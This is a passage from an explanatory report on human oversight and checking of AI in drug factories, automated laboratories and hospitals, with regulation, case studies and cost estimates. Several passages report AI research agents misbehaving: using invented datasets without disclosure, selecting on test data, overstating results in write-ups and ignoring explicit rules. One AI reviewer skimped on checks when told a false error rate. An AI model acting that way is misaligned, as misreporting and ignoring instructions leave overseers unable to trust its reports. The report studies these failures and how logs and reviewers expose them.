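The rules also require a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Each signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may use it. Signing with a password also requires a second element, such as a user name. An AI agent therefore can't sign for the quality manager, and a company that gave the agent her password would break the rules.

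Part 11 was written for people who enter data into computers, and it doesn't specifically require a company to record which model an AI agent ran on, what instructions it received or which documents it consulted. The FDA also said in 2003 that it would not normally enforce some of Part 11's requirements, including those on audit trails, though the underlying record-keeping rules remained in force. The EU's counterpart, Annex 11 of its GMP guidelines, goes further by saying that manufacturers should document the reason for a change and review their audit trails regularly.

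A signature also doesn't show that anyone read the document. The PxDx denials, for example, carried doctors' signatures. But Part 11 does provide a named person who can't easily deny having approved the record.

### The Purolea warning letter

The first known FDA enforcement action over AI in a drug factory involved a company that had not properly reviewed its documents. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected the company from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 2 April 2026.

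According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each product. The FDA replied that a company using AI to draft such documents must review them for accuracy and compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP). Purolea's failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a factory's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

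Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. A company might do this by making several batches under normal conditions and testing samples from each. When investigators pointed out the missing validation, the company said it hadn't known validation was legally required because the AI agent "never told" it.

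Purolea's problems went beyond its use of AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. The company had released products without testing them for microbes and had relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit had failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs. A company this careless would probably have broken the rules without AI, so the case is weak evidence that AI makes factories less safe.

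The FDA's warning letter to Purolea is better evidence that a final-decision rule written long before these AI agents existed can apply to them. The FDA needed no new AI law, and the letter doesn't cite Part 11. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an agent. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, by the European GMP training organisation ECA, interprets this as requiring a human in the loop.

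The missing validation shows that a reviewer has to know what a specification should contain before she opens it. Otherwise she can check every line against the law and still overlook a duty that the agent left out, much as the mammogram readers overlooked cancers that the AI hadn't marked. Purolea seems to have used the agent in place of that knowledge.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, but the danger remained because unexpired products were still on sale. The FDA asked the company to explain how it would verify these products' quality and to confirm that it would act quickly, with recalls if necessary, on any sign that they were substandard.

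### What Europe's draft Annex 22 would bar

European regulators may go further and keep some kinds of AI out of important decisions. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, a network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft of *Annex 22* to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft covers "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

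For such uses, the draft allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers should not use generative AI, including large language models, for these purposes. The table applies these rules to invented examples.

| Use in a factory | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A fixed model rejects vials when a camera image shows particles | Allowed, after testing |
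| The same model retrains itself on each day's vials | Should not be used |
| A language model decides whether a fault should hold up a batch | Should not be used |
| A language model drafts minutes of a planning meeting | Allowed, if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable |

Purolea's specifications and production records are arguably critical, since they determine what goes into the product. If so, a European factory could not have an AI agent draft them and a person clear them, as the FDA allows.

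Consistency makes a model easier to test, since an inspector can repeat a test and expect the same result, but it doesn't make the model right. A fixed model that overlooks glass fragments will overlook them every time. A developer can also make a language model much more consistent by having it always choose the most likely next word, but the draft excludes language models by name.

The draft's other requirements are stricter than most of what hospitals face. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to measure that process first. If human inspectors catch 85% of defective vials, the model has to catch at least 85%. The factory must also assess whether to retest the model after any change to the model, the process or the physical objects used as input. A similar rule would have required the X-ray hospital to make that assessment in March, when the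 new machine arrived.

Under sections 3.3 and 10.5, a factory may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the decision with the model's help. The factory must then keep records of the review and monitor the person's performance "like any other manual process". For very critical work or a lightly tested model, someone may have to check every output. Reducing the testing is risky because reviewers often miss a machine's errors, but the monitoring would help a good deal. The factory could put known defective vials into the line and count how many the operator catches after the model has passed them. This would measure *c*, the share of the model's errors that a reviewer corrects, which hospitals seldom know.

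Reviewers who approve outputs one at a time can also miss an error that would be obvious across many cases. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of deviations, or departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating. A later review found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely appeared in reports from a packaging site. A simple table of ratings by site was enough to reveal the problem. This is a single anonymous case from a compliance consultant, but the mechanism is plausible.

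None of this is in force. The document was still a draft in early November 2026, and Bhandari reports that it drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had expected to finish it by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

The ban on generative AI may also be relaxed. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, held after the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing such models. The agency asked experts whether guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) could make the models safe enough, and how much human oversight would still be needed. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

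### Reproducing a result and approving it

Research software has begun to keep good records, though no law requires it. Claude Science, a research application that Anthropic released in a test version on 30 June 2026, stores the exact code behind each figure, the software environment it ran in, a plain-language description and the full message history. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), these records let a scientist validate and reproduce a result months later.

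Suppose the biochemist's agent produces a graph showing that her enzyme works best at 45°C. With the stored code and the original data, a colleague can redraw the graph exactly. But if the agent misread a concentration and prepared half the wells wrongly, the colleague will get the same wrong answer. Rerunning the code tests whether the graph follows from the data. To find out whether the enzyme works best at 45°C, someone has to repeat the experiment or at least check how the agent set it up.

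Claude Science also has a reviewer, but it is another AI agent. It looks for incorrect citations, numbers with no traceable source, and figures that don't match their code, and corrects problems as the work proceeds. This should catch many mistakes that a tired scientist would miss. It may not catch an error that both agents share, and it doesn't make a human responsible for the result.

Anthropic's announcement describes how people approve computing resources more clearly than how they approve conclusions. The software requests approval before accessing new computing resources, and the scientist can review or revoke the decision. To record scientific approval, a laboratory could borrow the form from Part 11 and store with each figure who approved it, when, which version they saw and what their approval meant. A signature alone could mean that the person checked the code or that they repeated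 the experiment, which are very different claims.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Stephen Francis's group at the University of California, San Francisco, used the software to study inherited risks of brain tumours in roughly a tenth of the usual time, and independently validated the results.

### Finding faults from the paper and from the logs

Certain faults may be almost impossible to find from the finished paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research from the first idea to the written paper.

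In one test, researchers gave the systems data in which 20% of the answers were deliberately wrong, so a method that used this data as given should have scored about 80% at best. Two runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The system had used a reduced or invented dataset instead of the one provided, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. When they didn't, a reader would have seen an excellent result with nothing obviously wrong.

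Both systems also chose which experiments to pursue using scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep aside for a final check. To show this, Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores of five candidate projects so that the weakest in training looked the best. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked that project before the swap, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault, including misuse of test data and selective reporting. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without.

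| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped most in detecting leaks of test data into training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

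This is the most direct evidence in the report's three settings that detailed records expose failures, though it doesn't show how well human reviewers would do. The auditor is also an old model, and it was checking for a fault specified in advance. The researchers planted some of the faults and altered the logs to match. A failure that left no trace in the logs would be harder to catch.

The false alarms matter more outside the experiment, where faulty papers may be a minority. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-generated papers and 100 have one of these faults. The auditor would flag 47 of the faulty papers and about 399 sound ones if it saw only the papers, so 11% of its flags would be right, hardly better than choosing papers at random. With logs and code, it would flag 78 faulty papers and 270 sound ones. This would double the share of correct flags to 22%, but an editor would still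 have to investigate 348 papers.

Newer systems also write unreliable accounts of their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups overstated these results. A supervisor who relied on the write-up could have approved a method that barely worked.

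Experts can judge such work better if they know the problem well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They then asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers is a tiny sample, and few journals can find a reviewer who has already spent months on the same question.

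The agents in that study also ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek a review from an AI tool and how long the paper could be, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on telling an agent to keep a log or stop for approval. The software around the agent should write the log and block the next stage until a person approves it.

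### The steps that need a person

Luo and colleagues describe two research systems, Carl and Zochi, that build in such stops. Human experts must verify the work before experiments begin, before the system writes up the results, and after it finishes the write-up. These stops are sensible for research done on a computer. In a physical laboratory, the case for human approval is strongest where a mistake is dangerous or hard to reverse.

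| Step | If the agent is wrong | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next 96 test conditions | The laboratory loses a plate and some hours | The agent, within set limits |
| Making a toxic or infectious material | Staff or the public may be exposed | A safety officer and the responsible scientist, before the robot starts |
| Setting a dose for a trial volunteer | The volunteer may be injured | The trial's physician, within an approved protocol |
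| Releasing a batch of medicine | Patients may take it before a recall | The factory's quality unit |
| Publishing a finding | Others may rely on it for years | The named authors |

The law already requires a person at some of these points. In the EU, a "Qualified Person" named on the manufacturer's licence must certify each batch of medicine before release. This final-decision rule works partly because a factory makes far fewer batches than a hospital takes X-rays, so the person has time to read each batch's file.

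Sorting steps by danger is harder when the danger comes from combining them. An agent might order three ordinary chemicals on different days and then mix them into something poisonous. A reviewer who saw each order separately would approve all three. Reviewers should therefore see the whole recipe before approving a synthesis, and software outside the agent's control should check the materials against a list of hazards.

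Publication belongs in the table because of cases like the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its researchers announced that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) recounts how the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the claims and concluded that none of the compounds was truly new. *Nature* later published a correction. The robots had made materials, and nobody was hurt. The mistakes were in identifying the materials, and a chemist who carefully checked the measurements before publication might have caught them.

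Human authors had put their names to that paper and reviewers had read it, so having people at the final step isn't enough. The correction came from specialists who had the motive and knowledge to look closely. Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry that such people will become rarer, because young scientists in automated laboratories may never learn how an instrument behaves when something is wrong. This is their opinion, but it fits the evidence on deskilling from medicine and programming.

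### Stopping an automated laboratory mid-run

Stopping the AI doesn't necessarily stop the machines. Suppose the enzyme agent has sent the robot instructions for all 96 wells of a plate, and the biochemist notices after the robot has done 40 that the concentration is wrong. If she only closes the agent's window, the robot will carry on with the other 56. She has to halt the robot, clear its queue, and cancel any orders the agent has placed with suppliers, some of which may already have shipped.

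Cutting the power may be the wrong way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, which is clearly right for a robot arm about to hit someone.

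A chemical reaction may need some of its equipment to keep running after the system is stopped. If a reaction gives off heat and the stop button also turns off the cooling pump, the mixture can get hotter, react faster and eventually burst its container. Losing the stirrer can be as bad, since unreacted material builds up and then reacts all at once. So although the robot arm should stop moving, the vessel may need to stay cooled, stirred and ventilated, with no more chemicals going in. The laboratory has to determine the safe state for each process before the run starts, and the controls that maintain it shouldn't depend on the AI.

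For ordinary experiments, the main loss is data. The biochemist's first 40 wells will sit longer than planned, and enzymes often lose activity over time. If the plate includes a few wells with a known enzyme, she can compare their activity with the usual value and decide whether to keep any results. She should also record which wells the robot had filled and when. If the agent restarts without that record, it may count the 56 empty wells as failures and plan its next round accordingly.

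A drug factory can quarantine a doubtful batch and have people inspect the vials by eye while the camera model is off, but it can't pause freely at every stage of production. GMP rules set time limits for stages where delay could affect quality, and a half-filled batch of a sterile injection may have to be thrown away. If the drug is already scarce, the stop will also affect patients.

### Speed and the checking bottleneck

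Opponents of extra checks can point to what faster research might achieve. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Co-Scientist, its AI research agent, took two days to propose a hypothesis that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out. The result, about how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance, was unpublished. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of his showed any benefit in human liver cells, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring. The developer selected these successes, the liver test involved very few drugs, and results in cells may not hold in patients. But liver scarring leads to 1.4 million deaths a year, so delaying a treatment could also do great harm.

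In both examples, someone had to test the idea in a laboratory. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow because cells need time to grow and reactions take time to finish. It expects automated laboratories to help, though they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage.

Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in facilities to run their experiments, and Google DeepMind expects this shortage to worsen as agents produce more hypotheses. Computers can check some mathematical proofs, but Thang Luong, who led the company's work on the proof-writing system Aletheia, still warns of "proof indigestion", where AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. These views come from a company that builds such agents, and it gives no figures for how many ideas are waiting. A longer list of ideas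 isn't necessarily a problem if the best ones are tested first.

A backlog of untested ideas can be an argument for or against human approval, depending on the stage at which approval is required. If an agent proposes 50 hypotheses a week and the laboratory can test 5, a person or a system has to choose which 5 to test. A scientist can spend two hours choosing without delaying the work, because the other 45 would have waited anyway.

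Requiring approval in the middle of an automated run causes more delay. Suppose the enzyme agent needs ten rounds of six hours each. Running day and night, it finishes in 60 hours, or two and a half days. If the biochemist must approve each round and works from nine to five, a round that starts at nine in the morning ends at three, and the next ends at nine in the evening, after she has gone home. The agent then completes two rounds a day and takes four and a half days. She could avoid nearly all of this delay by approving limits in advance, such as a temperature range of 20 to 60°C and a fixed list of chemicals, and requiring the agent to stop only before going outside them.

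An essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, warns of a "responsibility gap" in which no human is clearly responsible when an AI system's errors or fabrications cause harm. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports the essay's suggestions that institutions may need specialists in validating AI work, and that some decisions, such as awarding funds or approving publication, may warrant strict limits on automation. The gap is narrower than this suggests for published papers, because leading journals refuse to list AI as an author and hold the human authors responsible for everything in the paper, but it is harder to establish whether those authors can check what they sign.

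Google DeepMind wants to let peer reviewers use agents as well, particularly for objective tasks such as finding errors. It also suggests "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs that led to a key insight. These cards would be quick to read but would leave out the discarded experiments and altered datasets that Luo and colleagues found in the full logs.

Checking AI output may take less time than talk of a bottleneck suggests. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Claude Science to produce about ten long review articles, many of them over 100 pages. Each could previously have taken his team up to two years. AI reviewers checked the citations, and his team is working with human experts to improve those reviewers. If an article cites 500 papers and a scientist spends ten minutes comparing each paper with the article's description of it, the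 check takes about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. Even with this check, the article would be finished far sooner than under the old method, and its author would have a reason to trust it.

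## What the requirements cost and who pays

In a hospital, checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. If an AI tool reports on an X-ray in seconds and a radiologist then spends three minutes checking it, nearly all the time spent on that X-ray is still staff time that the hospital pays for by the hour.

### The bill for one X-ray tool

Suppose the hospital uses the tool every day, for a total of 73,000 scans a year. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* values an American radiologist's time at about $284 an hour, which is median pay divided by 2,000 working hours. That figure excludes pensions, insurance and premises. The table also assumes $100 an hour for a safety officer, 20 megabytes per image, and $300 per terabyte per year for storage.

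| Item | Assumption | Hours a year | Cost a year | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the log, with a copy of every image | 1.5 terabytes | – | $440 | Under 1 cent |
| Reading the log | Safety officer one hour a week, senior radiologist two | 156 | $35,000 | $0.48 |
| Checking a sample | 10 scans a day, 3 minutes each | 183 | $52,000 | $0.71 |
| Keeping a radiologist in practice | 20 scans a day without the tool, 4 minutes each | 487 | $138,000 | $1.89 |
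| Covering ten days of suspension | 200 scans a day, 4 minutes each | 133 | $38,000 | $0.52 |
| Reviewing every scan | 200 scans a day, 3 minutes each | 3,650 | $1,037,000 | $14.21 |

Everything except the full review costs about $263,000, a quarter of what the review costs. The hospital could avoid spending $52,000 on sampling by comparing the tool's reports with the 20 scans that the radiologist reads without it. Lower pay would reduce nearly every row by a similar proportion, so costs at a European hospital would be lower but their ratios would be much the same. The table leaves out the one-off work of connecting the tool's log to the hospital's reporting system, for which no good general figure exists.

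The million dollars replaces a larger expense. Without the tool, radiologists would read all 200 daily scans at four minutes each, which would cost $1.38 million a year. A hospital that must review every report still saves about $346,000 a year, or $4.74 a scan, before it pays for the tool. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, which proposes a way for insurers to pay for such tools, uses an illustrative fee of €12 a case. At that price, the tool would cost more than the radiologist time it saves, and the hospital would have to justify it by its effect on accuracy.

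### What hospitals and developers have measured

Researchers don't seem to have measured the costs of logging, stopping and sign-off separately in any single hospital. Cost studies often leave out the relevant work. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of introducing the system and 57% the cost of running it.

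One of the more detailed accounts of cost comes from Canvas Medical, which develops and sells Hyperscribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing marking criteria for 823 test cases. That time is worth about $92,000 at $100 an hour, the rate implied by the paper's other figures. Computing cost about $25,000 across seven versions of the software. Once the criteria exist, testing another version costs only about $3,600, so a developer can afford to retest after every significant update. These figures omit the engineers' time and the work of following up clinicians' complaints.

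Staff at Duke University's health system built Scout, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites its sources. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 logged tasks in 11 months and about $131,000 in model fees. The median fee per task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August. Duke sent the logs to a security system it already had, which presumably kept the extra cost low.

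Scout took more of people's time. The security and governance review lasted four months, and by early August 2,671 clinicians had taken a compulsory course of about 11 minutes, roughly 490 hours in total. Yeh and colleagues don't say how many hours the reviewers worked. Clinicians had saved 752 prompts for reuse, but only two had gone through approval for use across the health system. Approval may be slow, or most of the prompts' owners may never have wanted it.

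Auditing two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. At $100 an hour, the work would cost less than $6,000 a model, so the delay may have mattered more than the wages. Ferrum Health, which sells a platform for running medical AI, cites a Stanford estimate that integrating one model into a workflow costs over $200,000. That figure covers more than safety, and Ferrum uses it to make its own product look inexpensive by comparison.

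A hospital can also pay for support that the developer doesn't bill for. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, at no apparent extra cost per user. Ten people supported the scribe. If each cost $100,000 a year, that would be about $400 per clinician per year, though much of their work was training and troubleshooting that the health system would have needed even without safety rules.

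### Do clinicians save time if they must check AI drafts?

AI tools that write clinical notes probably save staff a little time. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at UCLA Health, published in 2025, one AI scribe cut the time doctors spent writing notes by about 10% compared with a control group, while another made no clear difference. Wang and Wang report larger savings in three Taiwanese hospitals, where nurses correct and confirm AI-written handover notes. The hospitals estimated that they saved between 474 and 981 hours a month, for running costs of at most $2,464. They did not count those hours as money saved, because a hospital spends less only if it then pays for less overtime or fewer staff.

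Correcting drafts takes work, but researchers rarely time it. At UCI Health in California, clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to the notes from 200 consultations, or about nine per consultation. At a German eye clinic, though, doctors using an AI assistant worked faster with no significant increase in revisions.

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages look less promising. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors at UC San Diego who received drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and no less time replying. Newer models may write drafts that need less correction, but there are few good recent measurements of how long doctors spend checking them.

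Checking outputs also limits how much a better model can save. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, found that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess one AI product, at a cost of $86. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that checking time alone would limit GPT-5 to 3.6 times a person's speed, even if every answer were right. To get past that limit, developers have to make outputs quicker to check, for example by linking each claim to its source, as Scout does. In a randomised trial, Scout cut the time clinicians took to complete tasks by 38% without making their answers less accurate.

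A clinician can also save time by not checking. Lijo tested this with an AI that reviewed another AI's business briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before he gave it the false error rate. The experiment involved no people, but it shows why a study of AI scribes should count the errors left in the final notes as well as the minutes saved.

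### Estimates for the EU AI Act

Nobody has measured what the Act's high-risk duties cost, because they don't apply yet. The main official forecast is a 2021 study for the European Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the study's best-known result, that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment. At that rate, a developer that spent €1 million on the X-ray tool would pay €170,000 to comply.

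The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the Commission's figures to predict that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS (2021) objected that the critics had misused its numbers. It had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but only a company without such a system would pay the full amount. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Device law already requires the developer of the X-ray tool to have a quality system, so CEPS has the stronger argument in medicine.

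A newer industry estimate is still high, at €300,000 a year in operating costs. It comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, cited in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine. This would add about €4 to each scan if only one hospital bought the X-ray tool, or about 4 cents if 100 similar hospitals did.

These estimates mostly cover developers' costs, and the official forecast may be weakest on what hospitals would pay. The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At the American radiologist's rate, treating a euro as a dollar, that would pay for 18 to 28 hours, enough to review the X-ray hospital's scans for two or three days. The figure is therefore plausible only if oversight means occasional monitoring.

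### Who pays and who benefits

Developers pay for testing and documentation, and can spread the cost over every hospital that buys the product. The hospital pays for local checks and for the fallback. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* describes a "flipped responsibility" in which the health system is now accountable for validating AI, rather than the vendor or regulator.

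Clinicians bear the burden when their employer gives them no time to check the AI's work. Participants in the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* wanted each project to have an AI lead whose work plan included time for the job. One called the amount of work "unbelievable". HFMA (2026) notes that American doctors who bill by time also earn much less for a visit if AI shortens it from 30 minutes to 15. But doctors may stay in their jobs longer if AI spares them paperwork. Robert Wachter told Medical Economics (2026) that this is the larger benefit of AI scribes at his university, since replacing a primary care doctor can cost about $1 million.

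Insurers seem to pay for little of the checking, though they gain from it. When the tool misses a tumour, the patient suffers and the insurer pays for more expensive treatment, which may earn the hospital more. In the worked example in *Valuing diagnostic AI*, the insurer saves €14.05 a case through fewer errors and pays a €12 fee, which leaves about €2. That would cover the roughly $1.19 a scan for reading the log and checking a sample at the X-ray hospital, but not the $14 for reviewing every scan.

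Liability can lead hospitals and developers to spend more on checking, because they then pay for some of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical model, predicts that companies will hire expert checkers where failure is expensive for them. Otherwise, it predicts, they will deploy AI without expert oversight whenever checking costs more than their budget allows. It also predicts that checking costs more where errors take a long time to appear, as with a missed tumour.

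### Small and rural hospitals

American hospitals with less money monitor their AI less. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which uses a national survey, reports that in 2024, 58% of hospitals using machine learning monitored it after launch, with large gaps between types of hospital.

| Better-resourced group | Share monitoring all or most models | Comparison group | Share monitoring all or most models |
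|---|---|---|---|
| More than 400 beds | 65% | Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| Urban | 62% | Rural | 51% |
| Part of a hospital system | 62% | Independent | 38% |

Hospitals reported this themselves, and the survey didn't measure the quality of the monitoring. Budgets show the same pattern. Advisory Board (2025) cites a market survey of 182 hospital leaders in which large systems planned to spend a median 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and small hospitals 2.3%. Small hospitals also have smaller budgets, so the gap in dollars must be even wider.

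More money would only partly help, because a small hospital also has too few patients. Detecting a rise in the X-ray tool's error rate from 5% to 8% takes about 383 checked scans, as calculated earlier. A hospital with 10 scans a day would need more than five weeks even if a radiologist checked them all. Twenty such hospitals could pool their results and have enough scans in two days, but they would still have to look at each machine separately.

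*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes existing programmes from the American College of Radiology that help hospitals test models on their own data and monitor them in use. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports a suggestion to copy the regional centres that once helped American clinics adopt electronic records. A regulator could collect the test results and, once a few hospitals found a fault in a tool, warn every hospital using the same version. A small hospital would still have to find a radiologist to take over when it switches the tool off, because neither the support services nor the regulator could supply one.

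### The cost of doing without

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model that prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients. During the pandemic, the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Scientific American reports that it failed to prompt doctors hundreds of times, so some patients may have had chemotherapy they would have refused. Staff discovered the decline in a routine check. At UW Health in Wisconsin, a change to an AI scribe's template coincided with a drop in diagnosis code accuracy from 79% to 35%. According to Wang and Wang, staff noticed because they were monitoring the scribe, and they then redesigned the template and retrained users.

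A log can pay for itself after a single fault. Re-reading the 6,000 scans that a faulty version of the X-ray tool handled in 30 days would cost about $85,000. Without a record of the version, the hospital would have to re-read a whole year's scans, at a cost of over $1 million. The $5.5 million that Memorial Healthcare System paid after failing to review its access logs would fund more than 150 years of reading the X-ray log, though one large settlement is weak evidence of the average hospital's risk. Nobody seems to have published good figures on what AI recalls and lawsuits cost hospitals.

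### When checking is worth it

Lijo gives a formula for the error rate below which checking doesn't pay:

*q*† = *κ* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

*κ* is the average number of minutes needed to find an existing error, *c* is the loss from an undetected error, converted into minutes of the checker's time, and *R* is the time needed to correct an error. Suppose the radiologist needs three minutes to find an error and two to correct it. The table also uses Lijo's rule for how many consecutive outputs she would have to check without finding an error to be 95% confident that she could safely stop.

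| Cost of an undetected error | In her minutes | Check if the tool is wrong on more than | Clean scans needed before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150, such as an unnecessary follow-up | 32 | 10% of scans | About 30 |
| $2,000 | 422 | 0.7% | About 420 |
| $100,000, for a missed tumour | 21,100 | 0.014% | About 21,000 |

A hospital that does 200 scans a day could check 21,000 in 15 weeks, while one that does 10 a day would need nearly six years. But if the smaller hospital has a radiologist, reviewing every scan would cost it only about $52,000 a year, so it has less reason to stop the reviews.

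Errors that staff can easily undo do less harm, so a hospital can tolerate more of them. If a clerk can fix the follow-up agent's wrong booking in five minutes, checking every booking beforehand may take more time than it saves. If the agent cancels a scan and nobody notices, the harm could be as great as that from a missed tumour.

The formula assumes, too generously, that the checker never spoils a correct report. The radiologist who reduced missed findings from 4 a day to 2.4 also raised false alarms from 6 to 9.3. *Valuing diagnostic AI* uses illustrative prices of $2,000 for a missed finding and $150 for a false alarm. At those prices, his review prevents a net $2,700 or so of harm a day and costs $2,840. If a missed finding costs $100,000, the review is worth more than 50 times its price.

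Hospitals could replace most of these assumptions with data. Their logs could show how long each check takes, and staff could record the hours they spend reading logs and investigating faults. Insurers' claims could show how much more treatment patients need after a missed finding, though someone would still have to put a value on lost health. Small hospitals should be in the sample, since published costs come mostly from large academic centres. For the radiologist with 2.4 missed findings a day, the break-even point is about $2,100 per missed finding.
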